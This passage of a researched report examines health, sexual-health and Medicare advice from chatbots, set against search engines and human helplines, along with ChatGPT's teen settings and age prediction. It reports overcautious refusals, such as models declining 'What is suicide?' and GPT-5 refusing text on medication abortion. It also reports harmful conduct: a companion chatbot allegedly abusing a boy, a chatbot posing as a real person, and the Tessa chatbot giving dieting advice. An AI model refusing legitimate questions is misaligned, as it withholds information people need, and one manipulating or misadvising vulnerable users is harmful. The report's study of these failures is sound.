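Passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety, either. Graders usually give credit for a helpline number, but Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. The review also describes models that were too cautious, refusing to answer "What is suicide?", a question a worried friend might ask. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, a helpline with an interest in the value of human support, but their main criticism is hard to dispute.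 They found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their suicide risk or use of treatment changed.

### Recorded cases and lawsuits

The facts are better established in some recorded cases of harm than in others. Zuromski and colleagues describe two American boys, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide after long or troubling exchanges with chatbots. The younger boy's mother sued Character.AI for wrongful death, alleging, according to The Independent, that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. This is her claim, not a court's finding. Even a complete transcript would not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

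In another lawsuit, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. This too is only an allegation, whereas the man with bromide poisoning has a firm medical diagnosis, although his doctors never saw what ChatGPT told him.

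Two cases involve older men. Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, who may have had cognitive difficulties after a stroke, suffered fatal injuries on his way to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be a real person. Joe Riley, 75, repeatedly put off recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools for medical advice. Reuters reported the first case and the New York Times the second. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly cited both in letters asking AI companies to give information to the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026).

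Reporters and lawyers hear about deaths and hospital admissions. They are much less likely to hear about a 15-year-old who eats too little for three months on a chatbot's diet, or a retired woman who pays a Medicare penalty for life because a chatbot gave her the wrong date. Neither may ever connect the problem with the chatbot. Recorded cases therefore probably leave out most of the harm from chatbot advice about nutrition and money, which would usually be slower and less dramatic.

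Companies are best placed to count such cases. The senators asked OpenAI, Microsoft and others whether they track hospitalisations, financial losses and deaths among their users, and how the patterns for people over 65 compare with those for younger users. They asked for answers by 31 August 2026.

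## Are chatbots better or worse than search engines and human helplines?

In the largest trial so far, which used chatbots from 2024, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical problem did no better than people who used a search engine or another source of their choice, and on one measure they did worse. Google has since put AI-written answers at the top of its results, so searching is now more like asking a chatbot. Nurses on a sexual health phone line did much better than older chatbots, but Medicare counsellors were hard to reach and often left out information. None of this research gives separate results for teenagers or for people over 65.

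### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common illnesses and agreed on the right next step for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. In one scenario, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema.

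The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing one of five next steps and naming the conditions they had considered. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

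When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right step less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out at about 45% of responses. The groups didn't differ significantly on the next step, which matters more for safety, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

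Bean and colleagues write on the project's web page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this when people are working out what might be wrong, but not when they are deciding what to do about it.

### Where the information was lost

The share of cases with a relevant condition fell in two stages:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
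|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

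The second loss was larger. In about half the conversations where a chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant didn't include one in the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A person without medical training has little basis for choosing between suggestions that sound equally plausible.

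Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. It told the first to rest in a dark, quiet room and the second to go to the emergency room. Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), that "very, very small words make very big differences". Here, only the second person had used the word "suddenly", which is medically important because sudden onset is a classic sign of a brain bleed. GPT-4o therefore had some reason to treat the two messages differently, but it should have asked the first person how the headache had started.

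### Age, and newer models

Bean and colleagues don't appear to have analysed their results by age. They tested whether education, English fluency, internet habits, medical knowledge and experience with chatbots made a difference, and they also broke the results down by sex. They built each group to resemble the UK's adult population, so some participants were presumably over 65, though people recruited through Prolific tend to be confident internet users. Nobody was under 18. The participants were also acting out an illness, and a frightened teenager or a 78-year-old in pain may describe a real one less clearly.

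GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone can't help much with naming conditions, because the older models already did so correctly 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. Most of any further gain would have to come from better conversation with users. More medical knowledge could help more with choosing the next step, which the older models got wrong almost half the time even with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

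No trial of this kind with 2026 models seems to have appeared, and simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When the Oxford team had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How often they did so in a given scenario was also unrelated to how often real people did. SAFE-Teen also relied on simulated users, so real teenagers' experiences may be better or worse than its results suggest.

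### Chatbots that ask questions first

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google tried to fix the missing-information problem. They trained a version of Gemini, called the Wayfinding AI, to draw out details that a person may not think to mention. It shows its clarifying questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so the user can get some advice before the questions end.

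In the main test, 130 American adults aged 21 and over each put a health question of their own to both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more efficient and better tailored to their situation, and its questions as more relevant. But the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. In earlier interviews with 33 people aged 25 to 75, participants valued the questions even when these delayed an answer by several turns. Those people had signed up for an hour-long session, though, and a teenager on a phone may give up sooner.

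Asking the right questions is also harder than asking more questions. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees conducted simulated psychiatric interviews. The experts scored 4.25 for professional interviewing, which includes gathering information efficiently, and the best models scored 3.72. For expressed empathy, the best models scored 2.16 and the experts scored 1.22. Patients might well prefer a model because it sounds kinder, even if it gathers less information.

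Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients before an appointment. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but patients at home have no doctor watching. The study also took place at only one hospital, had no comparison group, and was funded by Google's parent company.

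### Search and chatbots on the same questions

*Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health* (Burns, Bakaj and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 and Google. In February 2024, researchers asked both what to do after missing a day of the contraceptive pill, the same problem the girl had in the earlier example. A gynaecologist found ChatGPT's answers less accurate than Google's, and also vague, confusing and too long. ChatGPT gave no sources, even when asked.

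| | ChatGPT 3.5 | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 177 words | 34 words |
| School grade level | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Time to read | 45 seconds | 9 seconds |

The comparison makes Google look better than it should, because Google's column covers only the answer box and the short previews of the top results. A girl who clicked through would have had more to read. Google also got one question, while ChatGPT got a series of 11, including where to find emergency contraception and what it costs. Newer products got the missed-pill rule right in Psilopatis's test, so the finding about accuracy is now mostly out of date, but chatbots' answers on sexual health are still hard to read.

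Larger tests favour chatbots. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes-or-no questions. The search engines gave the right answer 50% to 70% of the time and the models about 80%. Most of the search engines' failures came from pages that didn't answer the question. Of the pages that did, 80% to 90% were right.

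The researchers also simulated two kinds of searcher. A "lazy" one believes the first page that gives a clear answer, while a "diligent" one reads until three pages have answered and accepts the majority view. The diligent searcher had to look at about five results instead of two, but made no better decisions. This casts doubt on the usual advice to check several websites, although a person, unlike the simulated searchers, can favor a hospital's page over a vitamin shop's.

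*Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026) covers a subject that concerns many teenagers. Experts gave the chatbots' answers a median quality score of 4.00 and the search engines' answers 3.50. The chatbots also did slightly better on readability, at 4.00 against 3.75. The team collected the answers in December 2024.

In both of these tests, the researchers supplied clear questions and graded the answers. The results are consistent with the Oxford trial, where chatbots also did well when given the whole scenario. But people in that trial had to decide what to type and what to believe. People using a search engine have to make the same decisions, but the NHS page on headaches lists the warning signs whether or not the reader thought to mention them. That may be why the control group named more relevant conditions, although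 Bean and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Who checks the answer

A chatbot gives the user one finished answer instead of a search engine's list of websites to choose from. This saves effort but hides the choice. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, asked 15 people to think aloud while using a GPT-4o chatbot for health questions. They argue that chatbot users still have to work out what to ask, judge the reply and decide whether to trust it, often without realising how much work this is.

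*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), a survey of 297 Prolific users, found that people cross-checked health information from chatbots less often than information from search engines and health websites. Only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it (19%). People were also less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than advice from those sources, and 30 of the 63 had done so (48%). They may have checked less partly because they were less interested in acting on the answer. With only 63 chatbot users, these figures are rough, and people's habits may have changed since.

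### When the search result is an AI answer

The control group in the Oxford trial searched when few people saw AI summaries in search results. Google's AI Overviews now appear above the links for most health questions. Gemini, the model behind Google's chatbot, writes these summaries from several web pages and cites them. Repeating the trial today would partly compare one chatbot with another.

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), researchers sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They found that:

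- The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS.
- After correction for errors by the program that did the checking, an estimated 56.7% of the statements with citations had support in the cited pages.
- The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness on doctors' checklists.
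- Where the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews also lacked sources more often in the high-risk group (17.6%) than in the low-risk group (6.4%).

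The low scores may partly reflect how the overviews were tested. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built for testing chatbots, and half of them were longer than 30 words. Few people type that much into Google. An overview of about 280 words also can't include everything on the doctors' checklists. Agnoli and colleagues didn't grade the ordinary search results with the same checklists, so they can't say whether someone who scrolled past the overview would have learned more. They did find that the ordinary results came from pages that scored higher on four of six measures of credibility.

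Results were somewhat better for shorter, real searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. The overviews were relevant 97% of the time, but only 11% contained any medical safeguard. Google sometimes also shows a "featured snippet", a passage copied from one website, on the same page. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. A pregnant 17-year-old would then have to work out which to believe, but she might at least notice that there was something to check, whereas a chatbot would give her a single answer without that warning.

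Few older adults have asked a chatbot about health, but anyone who types a health question into Google will probably see an AI answer. A retired man who distrusts ChatGPT may still be reading Gemini's answers in his search results every week. Surveys limited to chatbots will miss people like him, as will rules limited to products that people sign up for.

### The Melbourne nurses

The most direct comparison with a human service comes from the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre, Australia's largest public sexual health clinic. Between January and April 2024, its nurses recorded callers' questions and their own answers right after each call. Latt and colleagues put the questions to three chatbots, all based on GPT-3.5. One was plain ChatGPT. The other two, Alice and Azure, were given special instructions and information from the clinic's website and Australian guidelines. Azure could use only that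 information and had to indicate when it didn't cover a question.

Three sexual health doctors judged the answers to 195 questions. They marked the nurses correct on 192 (98.5%), and then compared the chatbots on those 192:

| Share of ratings that were "correct" or "mostly correct" | Alice | Azure | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 192 questions | 85.2% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| General sexual health (114) | 90.1% | 69.3% | 82.2% |
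| Specific to the clinic (78) | 78.2% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

ChatGPT's poor overall score comes largely from the clinic-specific questions, such as opening hours. It did far better on general questions, where it beat Azure. Azure lost marks for every question it couldn't answer, and when the researchers removed those 24 questions, its score rose to 79.2%. A caller might reasonably prefer "I don't know" to a wrong opening time. The doctors rated at least 94% of each chatbot's answers acceptably safe, so most of the mistakes would have wasted callers' time rather than harmed them.

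Using only questions the nurses had answered correctly introduced little bias. It guaranteed the nurses a perfect score on the remaining questions, but it removed only three. If Alice had answered all three correctly, its score would have risen from 85.2% to about 85.4%.

Other features of the study matter more. The doctors knew which answers came from nurses, and may have been kinder to colleagues. The nurses' notes were also much shorter than the chatbots' replies, with a median of 25 words against 105 for Alice, which left less room for mistakes. But the chatbots had the advantage of getting each question in the nurse's words, after the nurse had worked out what the caller wanted to know. The Oxford trial suggests that working that out is a large part of the job.

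Each doctor's rating counts separately in the percentages, so the 192 questions produced 576 ratings per chatbot. The published margins of error are calculated as if these ratings were independent, so they are probably too narrow. Alice's true score could plausibly be from about 80% to 90%, which is still clearly below the nurses' score.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current chatbot with web search could look up the clinic's opening hours. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. The improvement from ChatGPT to Alice is probably the more lasting result, because one researcher achieved it in about four weeks using public documents, and any clinic could do the same with a newer model.

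### The Medicare counsellors

Nurses at a specialist clinic are a demanding standard for comparison. The free counsellors at State Health Insurance Assistance Programs, who help Americans with Medicare, are perhaps more typical of what an older adult can get. Some of them are volunteers. In a mystery-shopper study, Dugan and colleagues sent people aged 55 and over to ask these counsellors scripted questions between September 2023 and August 2024.

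The shoppers made 306 attempts at 131 sites and completed 184 of them. All 45 in-person visits succeeded, but only 139 of 261 phone attempts did (53.3%). Attempts failed most often because nobody called back after the shopper left their details.

Callers who got through usually heard accurate information, but it was often incomplete. On average across the questions, 40.0% of answers were accurate and complete, 34.3% were accurate but incomplete, and 6.7% were wrong. Most of the rest didn't really answer the question. Almost every counsellor (94.3%) gave some accurate information about how original Medicare differs from Medicare Advantage, but only 5.7% covered all of it. The chatbots that left out the warning about Medigap were similarly incomplete.

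The lowest score was 26.1%, for whether a particular doctor was in a particular plan's network. Only 9.1% of counsellors gave a wrong answer to this question, while 64.8% gave no real answer, for example because they told the shopper to contact the plan. Not answering is unhelpful but fairly safe, and better than a confident guess from a chatbot. Some errors were more serious. When asked whether someone with insurance from an employer could keep it, 11.4% of counsellors wrongly said that the person had to join Medicare or would be enrolled automatically. Some shoppers posed as people with both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 20.8% of the counsellors they spoke to gave wrong information about who pays for long-term care.

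Counsellors gave accurate and complete answers more often face to face (51.8%) than by phone (36.0%). Because callers had only a 53.3% chance of getting through, their chance of reaching a counsellor and getting an accurate and complete answer to a given question was roughly one in five (53.3% × 36.0%). No study has put the same script to a current chatbot. Doing so would be cheap and more useful than another test of chatbots alone.

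### The eating disorder helpline

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline for more than 20 years, mostly with volunteers. In March 2023 it told the staff, who had just voted to unionize, that the helpline would close. NEDA blamed legal risk and the growing number of callers in crisis, and denied that the union was a reason. It planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, but said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline.

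In late May, shortly before the helpline's planned closure, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day and lose one or two pounds a week. NEDA took Tessa offline within days, and by then it had also given up the helpline.

Before this, Tessa had a better record than most chatbots. Researchers had written it as a scripted program and tested it in a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell more among the women who used it than among those on a waiting list. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a generative AI feature. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said its contract covered the change. Either way, the trial was no longer good evidence for the product people were using.

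Eating 500 fewer calories a day is fairly ordinary advice for an adult with obesity, but it was dangerous here because the people asking were likely to have eating disorders. A volunteer on an eating disorder helpline would know that without being told, but a general diet answer doesn't account for it.

Nobody had measured how good the helpline's own advice was, so the case can't prove that the volunteers did better. It does illustrate a risk that comparisons of accuracy leave out. If a charity replaces its helpline volunteers with a chatbot and has to switch it off because it fails, the charity can't quickly rehire and retrain the volunteers.

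### What each source can do besides answer

The sources also differ in ways that no accuracy score captures. This table describes what is typical, and particular services vary:

| Source | Open at night | Asks questions | Can follow up or get help | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Yes | No | No | The company may store searches |
| General-purpose chatbot | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | The company may store conversations |
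| Clinic nurse | Usually not | Yes | Can call back or book an appointment | Professional confidentiality, with exceptions |
| Medicare counsellor | No | Yes | Can meet in person | Varies by programme |
| Crisis line | Often | Yes | Can often send emergency help | Usually confidential unless a life is at risk |

The clearest advantage of human helplines is that a person can get help for the caller. A nurse who hears a caller's speech become slurred can call an ambulance. A chatbot usually has to rely on the user to make the call, and may not give the right number. In the Oxford trial, one chatbot gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. Many chatbots also failed to refer teenagers in crisis to a specific service. A person can also follow up, though many of the Medicare counsellors never called back.

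Burns and colleagues point out that public chatbots offer no privacy guarantees and don't comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. A clinic nurse has a professional duty of confidentiality, though in many places it doesn't apply if a child seems to be in danger. But typing a question avoids the risk of being overheard on the phone at home.

Older adults may weigh the same features differently. Someone with poor hearing may find it easier to read an answer than to follow a counsellor on the phone, while someone with shaky hands or failing eyesight may find the phone easier. A counsellor can also look at a letter that claims to be from an insurer and notice that it is a scam, which a chatbot can do only if the person thinks to photograph the letter.

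The value of a quick answer depends on how long the person can wait. If a condom splits on Saturday night and the clinic is closed until Monday morning, a chatbot's advice to go to a pharmacy the next day is more useful than a nurse's perfect answer 36 hours later. A woman who turns 65 in the spring can usually leave a second message for the Medicare counsellor and wait for a reply, unless her enrolment window is about to close.

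## Do age limits and teenage settings protect without cutting off information?

ChatGPT's settings for teenagers are meant to restrict sexual role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting while allowing ordinary questions about contraception, food and money, but how well they do this in practice is much less certain. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages has at times misclassified about one in eight minors as adults, and the company's announcements don't include a figure for how often the teenage version refuses legitimate questions.

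Companies have set different age limits. Anthropic's terms have required Claude users to be 18, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from 13. About 100 million under-18s were using it each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. At that scale, even small flaws in OpenAI's rules affect many teenagers.

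### What changes on a teenager's account

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It is the same ChatGPT with different instructions and default settings. The table combines details from OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*.

| | Adult account | Teenage account |
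|---|---|---|
| Extra filter for sensitive content | Usually the user's choice | On, and only a linked parent can turn it off |
| Connecting medical records (US only) | User's choice | Available by default, but a linked parent can block it |
| Use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models | User's choice | On by default, and a linked parent can turn it off |
| Ads | Possible on the two cheapest plans | None |
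| Who can get a safety alert | One contact the user has chosen | A linked parent |

The filter makes ChatGPT more cautious about sexual and romantic role-play. OpenAI's list of affected topics doesn't mention contraception, infections or sex education, but it ends with "other sensitive or age-inappropriate content", which is vague enough to include them. A 15-year-old whose condom has split needs a plain answer about emergency contraceptive pills and how soon to take them. Whether she gets one may depend on whether ChatGPT treats the subject as sensitive or age-inappropriate.

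OpenAI's general principles don't resolve the tension between protecting teenagers and informing them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should not treat teenagers as adults or condescend to them. It should put their safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, and take extra care when they ask to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These aims are compatible for most subjects, but they conflict when a girl asks ChatGPT about emergency contraception so that her mother won't find out.

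On food, the filter covers content that promotes unhealthy dieting, extreme beauty standards or body shaming. This should catch a request for tips on starving, but it might not catch a healthy-looking menu with too few calories, like those in Bilen's test.

The protections for teenagers hardly cover money. OpenAI now tests its models on age-restricted goods and services, which could include gambling, but none of the listed settings concerns saving or student loans. That seems reasonable, since asking how interest works poses little risk to a teenager.

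OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a separate health feature that lets users in the United States connect medical records and data from their phones, so that ChatGPT can take them into account. A parent who blocks the feature on a teenager's account removes the connected data but doesn't stop the teenager from asking general health questions. The parent also can't read the answers, which is probably the most important rule for a teenager with a secret.

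### From a typed birthday to an identity document

Age assurance usually starts by asking users to type in their birth date. This costs nothing and requires no personal documents, but a 14-year-old can get past it by typing an earlier year.

OpenAI added age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals it uses, including the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the birth date a user entered, and it can change later, so an account that has worked normally for a year may switch to the teenage version.

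These signals could mislead. A retired teacher who helps her grandson with algebra every afternoon might be mistaken for a schoolchild, and a 16-year-old who fills in forms for his parents might be mistaken for an adult.

An adult who is mistakenly placed in the teenage version can prove their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. An identity document gives an exact date of birth, while a selfie allows only an estimate, which is enough to show that most 50-year-olds are adults but not to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

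Adults who don't want to verify their age can normally keep using the teenage version, although OpenAI says some accounts may get a separate notice requiring a check. Persona accepts only valid documents, so an older adult with a lapsed driving licence can't use it as proof, but he can try a selfie where his country's rules allow it. If that fails, he can still ask about his blood pressure in the teenage version.

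### How small errors add up

The only error rate reported so far is for minors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of them as adults. With 100 million under-18 users a week, that would be about 12 million people. "At times" suggests the rate varied, and it may have improved since.

There is no matching figure for adults, but some are mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were placed in the teenage version and considered the remedy an invasion of privacy.

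A system like this typically scores how likely each account is to belong to a minor, and the company decides how high the score must be before the teenage settings apply. Lowering that threshold applies the settings to more minors, but also to more adults. The following example has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18. Its numbers are invented except for the 12%, which comes from a real report.

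| | Higher bar | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 (12%) | 5 (5%) |
| Adults treated as minors | 45 (5%) | 135 (15%) |
| Everyone in the teenage version | 133 | 230 |
| Share of them who are adults | 34% | 59% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one here, so even a 5% error rate puts many adults in the wrong version. Moving to the lower bar protects 7 more minors but misplaces 90 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. If minors were a tenth of ChatGPT's users, the higher bar would misplace 45 million adults a week.

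Repeated checks can make this worse. Suppose an adult has a 1% chance each month of being wrongly placed in the teenage version, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

In December 2025 OpenAI said that it would use the under-18 version when it wasn't confident of someone's age, which sets a fairly low bar for treating a user as a minor. Whether that is a good choice depends on what the teenage version takes away. Most people would accept a 40-year-old losing only erotic role-play, but wrongly placing 13 adults in the teenage version for each extra minor identified is a lot if those adults get vaguer answers about contraception or weight loss.

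Mistaking a minor for an adult could also do more harm if OpenAI releases its planned "adult mode", because a 14-year-old could then get erotic text chats as well as weaker safeguards. OpenAI had planned to launch the mode in early 2026. Its own advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because members expected minors to get round the checks. In March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming, according to The Decoder.

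An adult mistaken for a teenager is also more likely to have the error corrected than a teenager mistaken for an adult. The adult gets an email and a prompt to verify their age when the account moves to the teenage version. A 15-year-old with an adult account has little reason to complain, and his parents can't fix the error because, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the age check. A parent is notified that the parental controls have ended only if the teenager's account was linked to theirs.

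### What a linked parent finds out

Parents and teenagers can choose to link their ChatGPT accounts, and either can unlink them at any time, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. While the accounts are linked, the parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off some features and receive alerts.

OpenAI alerts parents about self-harm or disordered eating only after a trained reviewer has identified a serious concern. It also notifies them about some conversations involving violence. The message briefly describes the type of concern but includes no part of the conversation. The alerts for disordered eating, new in August 2026, could help a girl who has been hiding how little she eats. But a teenager who knows that ChatGPT might contact her father could also stop mentioning food.

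Sexual health isn't on the list of reasons for an alert, so a question about a late period shouldn't trigger one. But a teenager who sees that her account is linked to a parent's may not know that, and she would have to find and trust a help page to learn what the parent can see. McBain found that many young people tell nobody what they ask a chatbot, so even a small doubt about privacy could put some of them off asking. OpenAI's help page gives no figures on how many alerts the company sends, how many prove right or whether teenagers ask less after linking. The company could check for a drop by comparing how often teenagers ask about health before and after linking their accounts, without publishing anything about an individual.

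The alerts also depend on families who are willing to use them. Bitdefender reports that critics worry the teenagers most at risk may refuse to link their accounts. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes calls the launch a good move in the company's *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, but notes that the controls work only if a parent sets them up correctly. A teenager whose parents have never heard of the feature relies on age prediction alone.

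### What the law demands

American states have acted faster than Congress. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This leaves room for sex education, such as explaining how to put on a condom. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, has rules on suicide risk and on reminding users that they aren't talking to a person. The GUARD Act, the US Senate bill that EFF and ITIF oppose, would bar minors from AI companions altogether.

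Other countries mostly rely on broader laws. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, which protects older adults as well as teenagers. The child safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025 and apply to some chatbots, such as those that search the web. In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from children.

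Courts and regulators add to the pressure. When OpenAI released age prediction, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how the company's chatbots affect children, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had knowingly released an unsafe product. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots.

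Nearly all of this pushes companies towards caution. A parent can sue over a harmful answer, but a teenager who got no answer about contraception is unlikely to sue. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a refusal even where the law allows an answer.

### Refusals

Some evidence suggests that models can become more restrictive about reproductive health without any announcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The text is mostly neutral in tone, so when a model refuses to repeat it, the subject is the most likely reason. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text on medication abortion (ending a pregnancy with pills). Around the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends such pills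 by post.

The timing doesn't prove that the bill caused the change, and Dai and colleagues present it as a lead for others to investigate. Refusals were rare overall, at 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. But even a low average rate matters if the refusals fall on the subject a person needs to ask about. The test also didn't examine age, and a model that won't copy out an article might still answer a question about it.

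A direct test of the teenage version would be simple. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the 30 ACOG questions on birth control from a teenage account and an adult account, add some messages in a teenager's own words, and have a gynaecologist compare the answers without knowing which account they came from. The audits of sexual health answers described earlier did not make this comparison. OpenAI has started to publish its own tests for under-18s. The tests described in its August announcement cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but the announcement doesn't mention a test of whether the model wrongly refuses legitimate questions.

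In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which offers other developers ready-made safety rules, OpenAI warns that vague rules can lead to "overly broad filtering". But its own catch-all about "other sensitive or age-inappropriate content" is fairly vague.

A refusal does the most harm when a teenager has no good alternative, such as notes from a good sex education class or a school nurse. A gay 15-year-old whose sex education covered only heterosexual couples may have nowhere else to ask except an online forum, where he could meet the kind of adults the age rules are meant to protect him from.

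### Rewriting a refusal

CR4T, the program that rewrites unsafe replies and refusals, is meant to avoid this drawback. An and colleagues tested it with 513 prompts, nearly all from two collections of risky questions that a child might ask. They gave each prompt to four fairly small, freely downloadable models and got 2,052 replies, of which 25 were unsafe and 237 were refusals.

Refusals therefore outnumbered unsafe replies by more than nine to one. An and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, even though some prompts asked for things no chatbot should give a child, so the ratio doesn't show that the models were far too cautious. One model refused 18.5% of the prompts and another 0.4%, so how often a model refuses evidently depends a good deal on its company's choices.

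CR4T turned 177 of the 262 bad replies (68%) into ones that an automatic check classed as safe and that weren't refusals. On sexual topics, it succeeded with 25 of 35. It succeeded with 95 of 99 replies from one model but only 31 of 91 from another.

Rewriting every reply, good or bad, worked less well than rewriting only the bad ones:

| | Unsafe | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.2% | 11.7% |
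| Every reply rewritten | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Only bad replies rewritten | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Rewriting everything raised refusals from 17% to 25% for one of the more cautious models. This is a warning for companies thinking of putting every message from a teenager through an extra safety step.

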